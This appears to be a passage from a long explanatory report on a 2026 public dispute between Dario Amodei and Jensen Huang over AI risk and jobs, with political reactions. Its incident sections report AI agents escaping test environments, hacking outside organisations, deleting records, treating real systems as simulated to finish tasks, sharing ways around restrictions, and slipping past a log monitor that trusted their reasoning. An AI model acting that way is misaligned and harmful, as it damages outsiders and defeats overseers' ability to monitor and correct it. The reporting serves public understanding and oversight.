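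The researchers also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the preceding history. The copies were much more likely to take those results as signs of a real system. Anthropic inferred that the model had been interpreting evidence in whatever way let it finish the task. The company called this biased reasoning and named recklessness as the other recurring fault.

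Huang's supporters could fairly point out that, according to Anthropic, none of the models pursued a goal beyond its exercise, hid what it had done or worked with other agents. Anthropic also thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out a cyberattack. It tested the hacking filters on its released models against the first three logs and found they would have blocked all three attacks.

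Anthropic's monitoring system, which reviews logs afterwards for sabotage and unusual recklessness, did worse than the previous safeguard. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident. When researchers removed the model's written reasoning from the log and left only its actions and their results, the figure rose to about 50%. With the reasoning included, the monitor had also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated.

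Anthropic has an interest in this story because it cites the findings as a reason for pacing frontier development. But shortly before a share sale, it also stopped blaming a misconfigured network and blamed its own product instead. METR's investigation, for which Anthropic promised wide access to logs and staff, is a better check on what happened than either of Anthropic's explanations.

### What the "tens of thousands" are

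A much larger number appeared three days before the White House lunch. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. These were not necessarily all cases like Hugging Face.

The count covers any episode in which a frontier model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. In some episodes the model tried to leave a test environment or get around a monitor, and in others it set up messageboards or wrote prompts for itself. The total includes failed attempts, and some episodes come from tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour. Most are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies.

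Mills's sources put the number of test runs at hundreds of thousands or more per company, so a total of tens of thousands of incidents is compatible with a low rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to leave its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task was impossible without doing so. At that rate, a million runs of that experiment would produce 15,000 incidents.

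Some of the episodes affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including some of the US government's. These cases, and the records that Opus 4.7 deleted, make Huang's remark that the incidents "did no harm" slightly too generous. The harm was still far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in Amodei's botnet forecast.

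### How well the models can hack

Tests are a better guide to ability than incidents, because the tester chooses the task and can give it to several models. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and considered the model so dangerous that the company began a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Sceptics replied that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe.

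*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published in June by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence. It separated finding a flaw, meaning a mistake in a program that might let an intruder in, from exploiting it, meaning turning it into a working attack, which often takes much longer. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a real jump in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

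A model that finds flaws helps defenders a great deal, because they can repair each one before anybody uses it. Skill at exploiting flaws also helps defenders decide which repairs are urgent, but it gives attackers an ability they lacked. This skill is the part of the jump that Epoch AI considered real, and it is also the part that best supports Amodei's alarm. The seven-month lead is modest, however, because ordinary progress would have produced the same ability by about the end of the year if the trend continued.

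The AI Security Institute tested the same model. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports continued improvement on short exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. But Quinn reported for the technology site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could seriously damage well-defended systems.

The July incident partly fills that gap, since Hugging Face and OpenAI both have capable security staff. Anthropic's first three cases add almost no evidence of the models' ability, because the models used basic methods to break into organisations with weak defences, and a moderately skilled human could have done the same.

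### METR's review, and the model OpenAI withheld

Anthropic publishes reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, and METR, an outside organization, has reviewed them. METR (2026) examined the February report on Claude Opus 4.6 and disagreed mainly about how likely the alignment assessment was to detect a problem if one existed. An early version of the model had broken into a stranger's machine the month before that report, and Anthropic did not discover it until August.

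On 20 October, three weeks after the lunch, METR published its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was correct. But it called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

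These judgements are compatible because a model can be safe for two reasons: it may be well aligned, or it may be too weak to cause a catastrophe even if it is badly aligned. METR agreed with Anthropic mainly for the second reason. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so a developer that relies on it needs to know when it no longer holds, and METR doubted that Anthropic would know.

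In this review, an independent evaluator with access to unpublished material thought the risk of catastrophe in July was low, which is close to what Huang has been saying about the present. But it thought the reason for the low risk was temporary, a view close to Amodei's case for more time.

On 28 September Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

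OpenAI had already paused training on its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to Mills. Altman said the company would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. In November OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The tests of GPT-6.1 Astra served their purpose by detecting a problem before customers had the model. They are weak evidence about how dangerous the model was, because OpenAI sets its own standard and outsiders cannot tell how far below it the model fell. Outsiders also cannot tell how many problems the tests missed.

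### What disclosures leave out

Companies decide which incidents to disclose and when. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, pointed out that OpenAI's first account of the Hugging Face attack did not say what data the agents had accessed or for how long. The account also left out the alarm of 27 June. It came out five days after Hugging Face's announcement, so both omissions may have been innocent, but the attack looked much less serious to readers in July than it did in August.

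Some incidents become public only because outsiders find them. On 4 September a group called the Nightingale Collective reported about 18,000 posts by AI agents on a little-known German wiki, where the agents had been sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed that its models were involved and, according to Muncaster, acknowledged that the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment that does not look like an ordinary security breach.

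Companies that search harder for incidents find more of them. Anthropic has a longer public list of incidents than Meta, but it reviewed hundreds of millions of records and published what it found. A developer that has disclosed nothing may have well-behaved models, or it may never have looked. Ranking companies by number of incidents would therefore make the most careful ones look worse.

The incidents also lack a common denominator, a count of the times something could have gone wrong. In July Anthropic had found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. After the wider search it had found seven among 481 million records, or about one in 69 million. Neither figure measures how often Claude attacks strangers when it can, because most of those runs offered no opportunity. To calculate that rate, Anthropic would need to know how many runs had both a working internet connection and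 a task the model could not finish legitimately.

After Anthropic's first report, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern but showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. The later cases make a pattern easier to see, at least among agents tested on hacking without their usual safeguards.

### What tests miss

The number of runs in a test is known, but it is small. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, a test of 150 runs has about a 1.5% chance of catching it. If all 150 runs are clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 2%. At a rate of 2%, a million runs would include 20,000 dangerous ones.

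Testers can raise the rate of harmful actions by making the situation more tempting. After its incidents, Anthropic built an exercise on a simulated internet in which the only solution lay outside the permitted area, and ran it 150 times. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures help compare models, but they are nearly useless for predicting the number of incidents because nobody knows how often such situations arise in real use.

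In every harmful run, the model's written reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way, and it was fake. The exercise therefore may not distinguish a safe model that does harm only in simulations from an unsafe one that mistakes the real world for a simulation. Models that recognise a test may also behave better than they otherwise would, which would make the results too reassuring.

Neither incidents nor tests measure the probability of human extinction. Estimating it from this record would require knowing how often agents escape, how often they would then resist people who tried to stop them, how often those people would lose, and how often the damage would be permanent. The incidents give a rough idea of how often agents escape, but there is no record for the other three. Amodei's 25% and Huang's 0% are both judgements about those three unknowns.

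### How each man can read the record

Huang can read the summer's incidents as engineering faults that engineers found and fixed. One contractor left an internet connection open, and an internal OpenAI service had a flaw. The companies had deliberately removed the safeguards that would have stopped most of the attacks. After the incidents, they tightened their test environments, and OpenAI withheld a model and paused training. Anthropic's newer models did better than Mythos 5.

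For Amodei, the important fact is that the failures happened before release, at companies whose large safety teams did not anticipate them. Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe. A better-sealed test environment would have prevented the break-ins but would not have changed the model's tendencies.

The history of Mythos 5 supports him on this point. Anthropic trained two versions, one of which included exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found the version without these exercises much more usable, and it scored only slightly worse on alignment tests, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's behaviour. Staff cared about safety and made a reasonable commercial choice, but their tests were not sensitive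 enough. This is hard to reconcile with Huang's view that the trade-off between innovation and safety is a false choice.

If Huang is right, incidents should become rarer and milder as companies repair their test environments, even while models grow more capable. If Amodei is right, better containment will help for a time, but the failures that get past it will be worse. The evidence is mixed so far. Mythos 5.1 never tried to leave its test environment in an exercise in which Mythos 5 tried to in about 60% of runs. GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model from another company, did badly enough on alignment that its developer would not release it.

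The record bears more directly on Huang's view that companies can be left to decide when to pause. On 27 June OpenAI's staff saw agents misusing an internal service, understood which test they came from and let the test continue. OpenAI has since written that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. An outside evaluator might have made the same decision that night, since the evidence looked much less serious than it does now, but the people who made it were deciding whether to interrupt their own company's test.

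## What employment figures show about the dispute over jobs

Jobs are the only subject in the dispute for which a government agency publishes independent monthly figures. Huang and Amodei were already arguing about jobs in June 2025, so this is one of their oldest disagreements.

### The two claims

In May 2025 Amodei forecast that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, such as junior posts in law, finance and software, and that unemployment could rise to between 10% and 20%. ifeng gave the timeframe as within five years, while *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Wipe Out 50% of White-Collar Jobs* (Ishtiaque, 2026) gave it as one to five years. Counted from the original statement, one to five years means May 2026 to May 2030.

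The forecast has two parts, and one could come true without the other. Law firms could stop hiring junior staff with little change in unemployment if the graduates they turned away found other work. Amodei also wrote only that these outcomes "could" happen and gave no probability.

Amodei has since changed his emphasis more than his numbers. In a policy essay in June 2026, he argued that AI may well cause large and lasting job losses even if governments try to soften the effects, because it reproduces so much of what human minds do. According to ifeng, he proposed better labour statistics, wage protection for people pushed into worse-paid work by AI, and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff. If demand for human labour fell permanently, he wanted governments to consider a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains.

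A week before the White House lunch, *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) described three Anthropic scenarios for the American job market, with different levels of disruption. The headline loss of one in five white-collar jobs within four years would be larger than the loss of half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though it sounds milder, if entry-level jobs make up less than 40% of white-collar work.

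News outlets were still reporting the five-year warning as current in November, as in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026). The fair deadline is still spring 2030, because the forecast could never be proved wrong if the five years restarted each time it was repeated.

"People talk about AI reducing jobs. Complete nonsense," Huang told Bloomberg in June 2026, as Phillips (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Says AI Job Losses Are Complete Nonsense*. At Dreamforce in September, he dismissed fears of mass job loss in much the same terms, according to a Chinese-language report by ifeng. He gave no figure or time frame. Read literally, his claim is already false, because some employers have cut jobs and used AI instead. He presumably means that AI will create at least as many jobs as it destroys.

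His reason is that software companies are employing more engineers, which he credits to AI agents. Employment can rise when a tool makes workers more productive. Suppose AI lets each engineer write twice as much software, and the price halves. If customers then buy three times as much software, the industry needs 50% more engineers, but if they buy only one and a half times as much, it needs 25% fewer.

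The outcome therefore depends on how much more people want when something gets cheaper, which varies by trade. Businesses may want much more software, but they need their monthly accounts done only once. The argument also assumes that the extra work will still require a person, which Amodei doubts.

### The latest American figures

US payrolls fell by 6,000 in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of about 90,000, but the unemployment rate fell to 4.0%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributed the lower rate to a drop of about 178,000 in the labour force, which consists of people who have a job or are looking for one. People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

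Neither number is strong evidence about AI's effect on jobs. A change of 6,000 is much smaller than the sampling error in a national payroll survey. Government employment fell by 12,000 and private employment rose by 6,000. The largest loss Rainey listed was 31,000 jobs in leisure and hospitality, where language models do little of the work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* linked the weak hiring to high interest rates and inflation.

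The unemployment rate could understate the damage, because the labour force shrank by about a million people in a year. J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) put the number of unemployed at 6.9 million. If everyone who left the labour force had stayed and failed to find work, the rate would have been about 4.6%, still less than half of Amodei's lower figure. That is a rough upper limit, since many of them will have retired or gone back to studying.

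The August figures are more useful on office work because they break unemployment down by education. Among people aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree, the unemployment rate was 2.7%, the same as a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). A general collapse of white-collar employment would show up in that rate. But the age limit leaves out most new graduates, the group Amodei's forecast is about.

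The same release includes job losses that fit his account better, though the statistics don't show what caused them. The information industry, which includes publishing, broadcasting and data processing, lost 23,000 jobs in August after losing an average of 8,000 a month over the previous year.

In October, job openings rose to their highest rate since May 2024, led by finance and professional services, which Irwin (2026), in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings*, classed as vulnerable to AI. This counts against the view that a collapse in jobs has begun, but openings are only advertised positions, and the hiring rate stayed flat.

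### Goldman's two numbers

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. They estimated in the same note that construction work exposed to data centres was 319,000 jobs above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from the construction figure leaves a gain of 111,000 jobs, which appears to support Huang's side of the dispute.

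Subtracting one figure from the other doesn't give a meaningful net effect on jobs. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that the layoff figure includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. The construction figure is an estimate of how far employment has run above trend, not a count of workers. Construction jobs also end when the building is finished, and people who lose office jobs may lack the skills for them or live too far away.

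The construction figure does support Huang's narrower point that AI spending has created a lot of work. The estimate has grown quickly, from 212,000 in Goldman's tracker at the start of June. But these jobs are in building the machines, and the dispute is about what happens to employment when companies use them.

### Why employers' explanations are poor evidence of cause

Goldman Sachs's count of 208,000 AI-linked layoffs could be too high or too low. A company that cuts staff because sales are falling may tell investors that AI has made it more efficient. Another may replace people with software and keep quiet about it to avoid bad publicity. Many technology firms also hired too many people during the pandemic and would have shrunk anyway. Faisal (2026) complained in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank has not shown how it arrived at the number.

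The monthly pattern is a reason to doubt the figures. In May 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 announced job cuts that employers blamed on AI, about 40% of that month's total. In October it recorded 1,265. AI's ability to replace people did not fall thirtyfold in five months, but a few large announcements, or a change in what executives find it convenient to say, would produce such a swing.

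Even an honest answer may not show whether AI has taken over the work. According to Lichtenberg, Andy Challenger of the same firm said in April that the money for these posts was going to AI, whether or not AI was taking over the work. A company that sacks 500 people to pay for computing has cut those jobs because of AI, though no model does their work. Such jobs could return if spending on AI fell, whereas Amodei predicts that machines will take over the work itself.

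To measure AI's effect on employment, economists need to estimate how many people firms would have employed without it. Goldman has tried this with a model, which as of June put the net drag at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. Its tracker also shows that sectors outside manufacturing that use more AI have weaker payroll growth and higher unemployment, and that these differences are statistically significant. This is better evidence than press releases, but a correlation between sectors doesn't rule out the possibility that firms already struggling were quicker to adopt AI.

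Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, also pointed out that there is still little evidence of productivity gains from generative AI at work. If the software isn't yet letting fewer people do the same work, something else probably explains a good part of the layoffs.

### How large the numbers are

The 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 through October 2026 average about 5,000 a month. American employers laid off or discharged 1.6 million people in September 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Job Openings Hold Steady at 7.5 Million in September* (2026), so the AI average equals roughly one in 320 of that month's layoffs. In October the total was 1.567 million (Carter, *Job Market*, 2026), and Goldman's AI count was only about 1,200, or one in 1,300.

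Amodei's forecast is much larger. The American labour force was 169.8 million people in August. At 4% unemployment, 6.8 million of them are out of work. At 10%, the lower end of his range, 17.0 million would be, an increase of about 10.2 million. At 20%, the upper end, the increase would be about 27 million. If everyone in Goldman's count were still looking for a job, they would equal 2% of the 10.2 million.

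For unemployment to reach 10% by May 2030, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 250,000 a month over the 41 months from December 2026, more than twenty times the drag in Goldman's model. Present trends would leave unemployment far below Amodei's numbers, so his forecast would hold only if AI's effect on jobs accelerated sharply. He expects this because he thinks AI progress itself is accelerating.

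Unemployment could pass 10% before the deadline without a wave of layoffs. Employers hired 5.4 million people in September. If they hired 5% fewer every month, with nothing else changing, and everyone they turned away kept looking, unemployment would pass 10% in that time. In practice, people would hold on to their jobs, so fewer would leave work and fewer vacancies would open, which complicates the calculation. Still, a modest fall in hiring, if it lasts, can raise unemployment to a level that 208,000 layoffs could not.

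The unemployment rate has reached 10% before, rising from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009, during the financial crisis. Amodei's upper figure of 20% would be the country's highest rate since the Great Depression.

### Why hiring can fall first

Leaving a post empty costs a firm almost nothing, but laying people off is expensive. The firm pays severance, risks lawsuits, frightens the staff it wants to keep and loses people who know how things are done.

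If AI takes over a fifth of the work in a department of 100 people, 20 of whom leave each year, the manager can stop recruiting for a year and end with 80 staff without dismissing anyone. Counts of AI layoffs would not include this department. The 20 people it would have hired lose out, and if it mainly recruits beginners, most of them are young.

Goldman Sachs economists judged in October that AI was already weakening hiring, particularly of younger workers, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). Unemployment among young technology workers has also risen above the rate for all technology workers.

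The layoffs may come later, and all at once. Lichtenberg (2026), in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, reported that Goldman's Joseph Briggs found companies have historically saved automation layoffs for downturns. In a recession, managers have to cut jobs anyway, and they can choose the ones that software could do. One in 11 American workers is about 15 million people. If they were all out of work at the same time, unemployment would be well inside Amodei's range. It would rise less if the losses were spread over several years, because most of those people would find other jobs in the meantime.

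Cameron reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that Goldman expects little hiring, few layoffs and close to full employment in 2027, with larger effects from AI in later years. The bank's forecast agrees with Huang's view of 2027 and somewhat with Amodei's view of the years after.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best evidence for Amodei's position comes from research on early-career workers. Economists rate each occupation's exposure to AI by how many of its tasks a model could do or help with, then compare employment in highly exposed occupations with employment in other occupations. Software developers and customer service agents score high, and care assistants score low.

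In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab published *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, which used monthly records for millions of workers from ADP, a large American payroll company. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The gap remained after they allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, such as a bad year for sales. Employment of older workers in the same occupations did not fall similarly.

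The gap seems to have widened. Faisal reported that an August 2026 study from the same lab put employment in this age group, in highly exposed occupations, about 19% below what it would otherwise have been. The figure compares actual employment with an estimate of what it would have been, so its accuracy depends on that estimate. It does not mean that employers dismissed 19% of these workers.

Rising interest rates are the main rival explanation. They rose steeply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, made deep cuts. Comparing workers within the same firm only partly addresses this problem, because a firm short of money may cut junior programmers before junior salespeople for reasons unrelated to AI.

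Another study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on pay or hours. It surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked their answers to official records. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much work on their own, and results from Denmark may not apply to the United States.

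Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that AI had no significant visible impact on the US labour market. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated this as a rebuttal of Amodei. McCrory compared occupations whose tasks Claude could easily do with less exposed ones, and found that unemployment had not worsened more in the exposed group. He argued that AI's abilities are too uneven for it to take over any whole job.

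According to 中财网's *Anthropic经济主管反驳CEO* (2026), McCrory accepts that young people in exposed occupations are finding it harder to get hired, but regards this as a normal adjustment. His result is compatible with Stanford's, because a graduate who can't find a first job in programming may work in a shop or stay at university, and neither raises the unemployment rate for programmers. Entrants are also a small part of any occupation, so a sharp fall in their numbers can barely change the average.

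### A forecast with three and a half years to run

McCrory expects AI to have no marked effect on overall unemployment until at least the summer of 2027, but he says the long-term effects are uncertain if AI starts to improve itself. If he is right about the coming year, the full rise in unemployment that Amodei has warned of would have to happen in less than three years, with the number of unemployed people growing by about 300,000 a month.

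That would be very fast, but the data cannot rule it out, because only 18 of the forecast's 60 months had passed by November 2026. Low unemployment today fits both men's views, since Huang would expect it every year and Amodei could expect it until the disruption arrives. It does count against the early end of Amodei's range. He said the disruption might come within a year, and unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, just after that year ended.

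Each month of ordinary figures should lower confidence in Amodei's forecast a little, and more so as 2030 approaches. The hiring of people in their early twenties deserves closer attention than the headline unemployment rate. If it recovers in exposed occupations when interest rates fall, Huang's view will be much more plausible. If it keeps falling while the companies that hire for those occupations grow, and unemployment among graduates over 25 starts to climb from 2.7%, Amodei's warning will have been correct but early.

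## How Anthropic, politicians, researchers and the public responded

Within days of the White House lunch, senators, researchers and one of Trump's advisers had publicly judged Amodei's warnings or the accord. They were responding to his public statements and the accord's published text. It is unclear whether Amodei, Huang or their companies have commented publicly on the exchange itself since the Journal reported it.

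### Amodei on the driveway

Soon after the other executives questioned him, Amodei told reporters outside the West Wing that the technology "has very real risks" and that how to address them "is still under discussion", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Basu reported that he also stressed the accord was only "a start".

He had just signed a document setting out internal controls and outside audits, so calling the question open implied that these were not enough. Zuckerberg used the same word that afternoon, but Amodei, who had been asking for binding rules since June, probably meant a first step towards them.

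Amodei's tone was mild, and he gave no date or probability. Huang, who had told CBS that concerns about AI safety were legitimate, could have said much the same. Amodei had been blunter two weeks earlier. According to a Wallstreetcn headline of 14 September, he said that the industry had lied for too long and that the risks were real, though nobody needed to shut everything down. But a few sentences spoken beside a president are weak evidence that the questioning had changed how he talks, and he returned to the dangers in his November essay.

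Altman made a similar point that day, telling CNBC, "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," as Rugaber and colleagues reported. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, was much more satisfied with the accord. He wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei was still asking the government to act, but if Sacks is right, it has little left to do.

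### Dinner with Trump

Trump had publicly attacked Amodei two weeks before the lunch. *Trump Slams Anthropic CEO Who Sounded Alarm About AI Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reported the criticism on 14 September, the day Trump called Huang at the All-In Summit.

The following week, Trump's allies sent the White House talking points about Amodei's part in effective altruism, Axios reported. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them consider AI one of the greatest threats to humanity. The talking points focused on the movement's oddities. A senior official also recalled that when Anthropic first suggested a private meeting months earlier, some people advised against it because "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

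Amodei missed the state dinner for Xi because of a scheduling conflict, and Trump then personally invited him to the White House. They had dinner on Sunday 27 September, two days before the lunch. Axios called the invitation a sign of thawing relations after a year in which every improvement had quickly reversed. CBS News' *Trump had private dinner with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) noted that Trump had rejected the safeguards Amodei wanted. Hours before the dinner, Trump had described his position on AI as "Let's go and let's win" (Constantin, *Let’s go and let’s win*, 2026).

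Relations between the two men improved more than the prospects for Amodei's policies. On the day of the lunch, Trump ruled out federal limits and said there would be no second place in the race with China. The American and Chinese governments had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Trump made clear that he wanted little more, saying, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." Amodei also wants America to stay ahead, but to use its lead to negotiate limits.

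ifeng reported that Trump praised Amodei on the driveway. The Associated Press story that NPR carried mentions only praise for the executives as a group, for developing a technology that would produce "unbelievable growth". Even if Trump did single Amodei out, he was presenting a united industry to the cameras, so a compliment would reveal little about what he thought of the warnings.

### Senator Moreno's letter

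Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on Monday 5 October with a complaint very similar to one the executives had reportedly made in private. He accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and of an instinct "to wreak havoc on the public SI discourse" (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). The timing may be a coincidence, since Moreno tied his letter to Anthropic's upcoming share sale.

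Moreno based his case on public statements. Amodei had put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, and he had told CNN that he agreed with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September, "on far more than I disagree with him". Moreno also cited Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who estimated the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at above 10%.

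He could not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings in Anthropic while warning them that its product "could ultimately lead to their extinction". He wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of nearly $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue.

The two messages are uncomfortable together, but they do not contradict each other, because a company can be likely to make a great deal of money and also have some chance of causing a disaster. Amodei would find it harder to explain why someone who sees a serious risk of catastrophe builds the technology at all. In the September essay, he answered that refusing would give up enormous benefits or leave AI to authoritarian states. Moreno could reject that answer, but he would then have to argue about the size of the risk, which he does not do in the quoted passages of his letter.

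Moreno also objected that the "panic-inducing commentary" leaves out how the technology can defend Americans against the threats Amodei warns about. This is partly unfair, because Anthropic had begun a large programme in April to secure important software using Claude Mythos Preview, and Amodei's essays describe cures for diseases as well as dangers. Moreno has a better case about emphasis, since people who know Amodei only from the 25% figure will have heard none of that.

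Wallstreetcn reported that Moreno did not deny that frontier AI carries risks. He wrote that America can deal with them without pausing development or giving up its lead. Amodei had asked for neither in September, so the two men are closer on policy than the letter's language implies.

It is unclear whether Anthropic answered Moreno. Amodei's November essay gives context for the 25% figure, but someone worried about public panic might still ask why he gave a number at all.

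### Power, money and the case against Amodei's motives

The argument about Amodei's language was already under way in August, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on *All-In*, a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei had said Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Fortune (2026) reported that Baker took this as evidence of a "maximalist" vision in which Anthropic and the government control access to the most powerful AI.

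Amodei replied with his long post on X on Saturday 15 August. Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026) describes it as a response to critics who thought his talk of centralised power and mass job losses had fed public hostility to AI. He conceded that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and wrote that the best way to counter criticism was "actually curing cancer" and other diseases. Huang might agree with this last point, since he too thinks the public hears too little about what AI can do for people.

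Baker's story is hearsay, because he did not claim to have heard the remark himself. Predicting that one company might become dominant is also different from wanting it to. But the suspicion is reasonable when the same company advises governments on who may build frontier models.

In the same post, Amodei backed a central regulator like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American stockbroking firms must join and pay for. FINRA writes rules, examines firms, and can fine or expel firms that break the rules. A federal agency supervises it. The accord did not create a regulator of this kind.

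Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state departments of motor vehicles, which issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. The comparison has some basis, because FINRA also requires brokers to pass exams before selling securities. Fortune replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but it does not establish how much a licence would delay companies that release several models a year.

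Other critics looked for a commercial motive. In July, the Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) cast Amodei as a "prophetic CEO" whose fears conveniently crush his competition. Two days before the lunch, Burke asked in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* what the two companies stood to gain from their warnings, and described both as seeking to shape how AI is controlled.

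On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made a different criticism in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*. They suggested that the real reason for a slowdown might be how fast Anthropic and OpenAI were spending money. If one company cuts its spending on new models, it falls behind, but if all of them agree to go slower, each can save money and keep its place. Wimbish and Dayen also asked why anyone should panic when the government could use existing laws. Huang's opposition to new laws therefore had some support among people with little sympathy for large technology companies.

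These theories about motive lead to different expectations, which makes them harder to believe. A company that wants to burden its rivals should favour rules that are expensive to follow, even if it keeps spending heavily itself. A company short of cash should mainly want an agreement to spend less, and should care little about whether outsiders inspect anyone's training. Amodei has asked for both strict testing and a slower pace, which fits either theory as well as his own stated reason. Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days before using new frontier models for its own research is slightly better evidence of sincerity, because no rival has to do the same.

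### Researchers and lawmakers who want binding rules

Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to put "so much faith in self-policing". He pointed to the recent hacking incidents and told the Associated Press that the consequences would grow as models improved. His argument does not depend on any forecast of extinction. If a more capable agent can do more damage with the same mistake, controls that were good enough this year may be too weak next year, even if companies make no more mistakes.

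Alex Pascal, who heads Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, objected to the competition itself. He blamed "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions whose consequences fall on the public, and called for strong liability and regulation. Amodei wanted joint action for a similar reason, but while Pascal wanted the law to change the companies' incentives, Amodei also hoped they could begin by agreeing among themselves.

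Shri Narayanan, an electrical engineer at Jia's university, viewed the accord more favourably. He thought it tried to balance regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, and pointed out that innovation includes making models safer. NPR reported that the companies had already adopted or promised some of the measures. The accord may therefore have done little to change how the most careful signatories behaved.

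Before Amodei published his September essay, some members of Congress had already asked for more than he did. On 10 August Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg and asked them to pause. He wrote that the companies were losing control of their technology and cited the first use of AI to create new viruses (Senator Sanders's office, 2026). He also called the break-in at Hugging Face "a clear violation of federal law", though this is less clear than he made it sound, since OpenAI does not appear to have intended the break-in.

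Coxon's resignation a month later made the subject urgent for more members. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted one House Democrat who wanted Congress to act "with urgency". A day earlier, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) had reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. When Amodei's essay appeared on 12 September, some lawmakers replied that pacing was not enough and called for liability laws and a ban on superintelligence, according to *'Hit the Brakes'* (Common Dreams, 2026).

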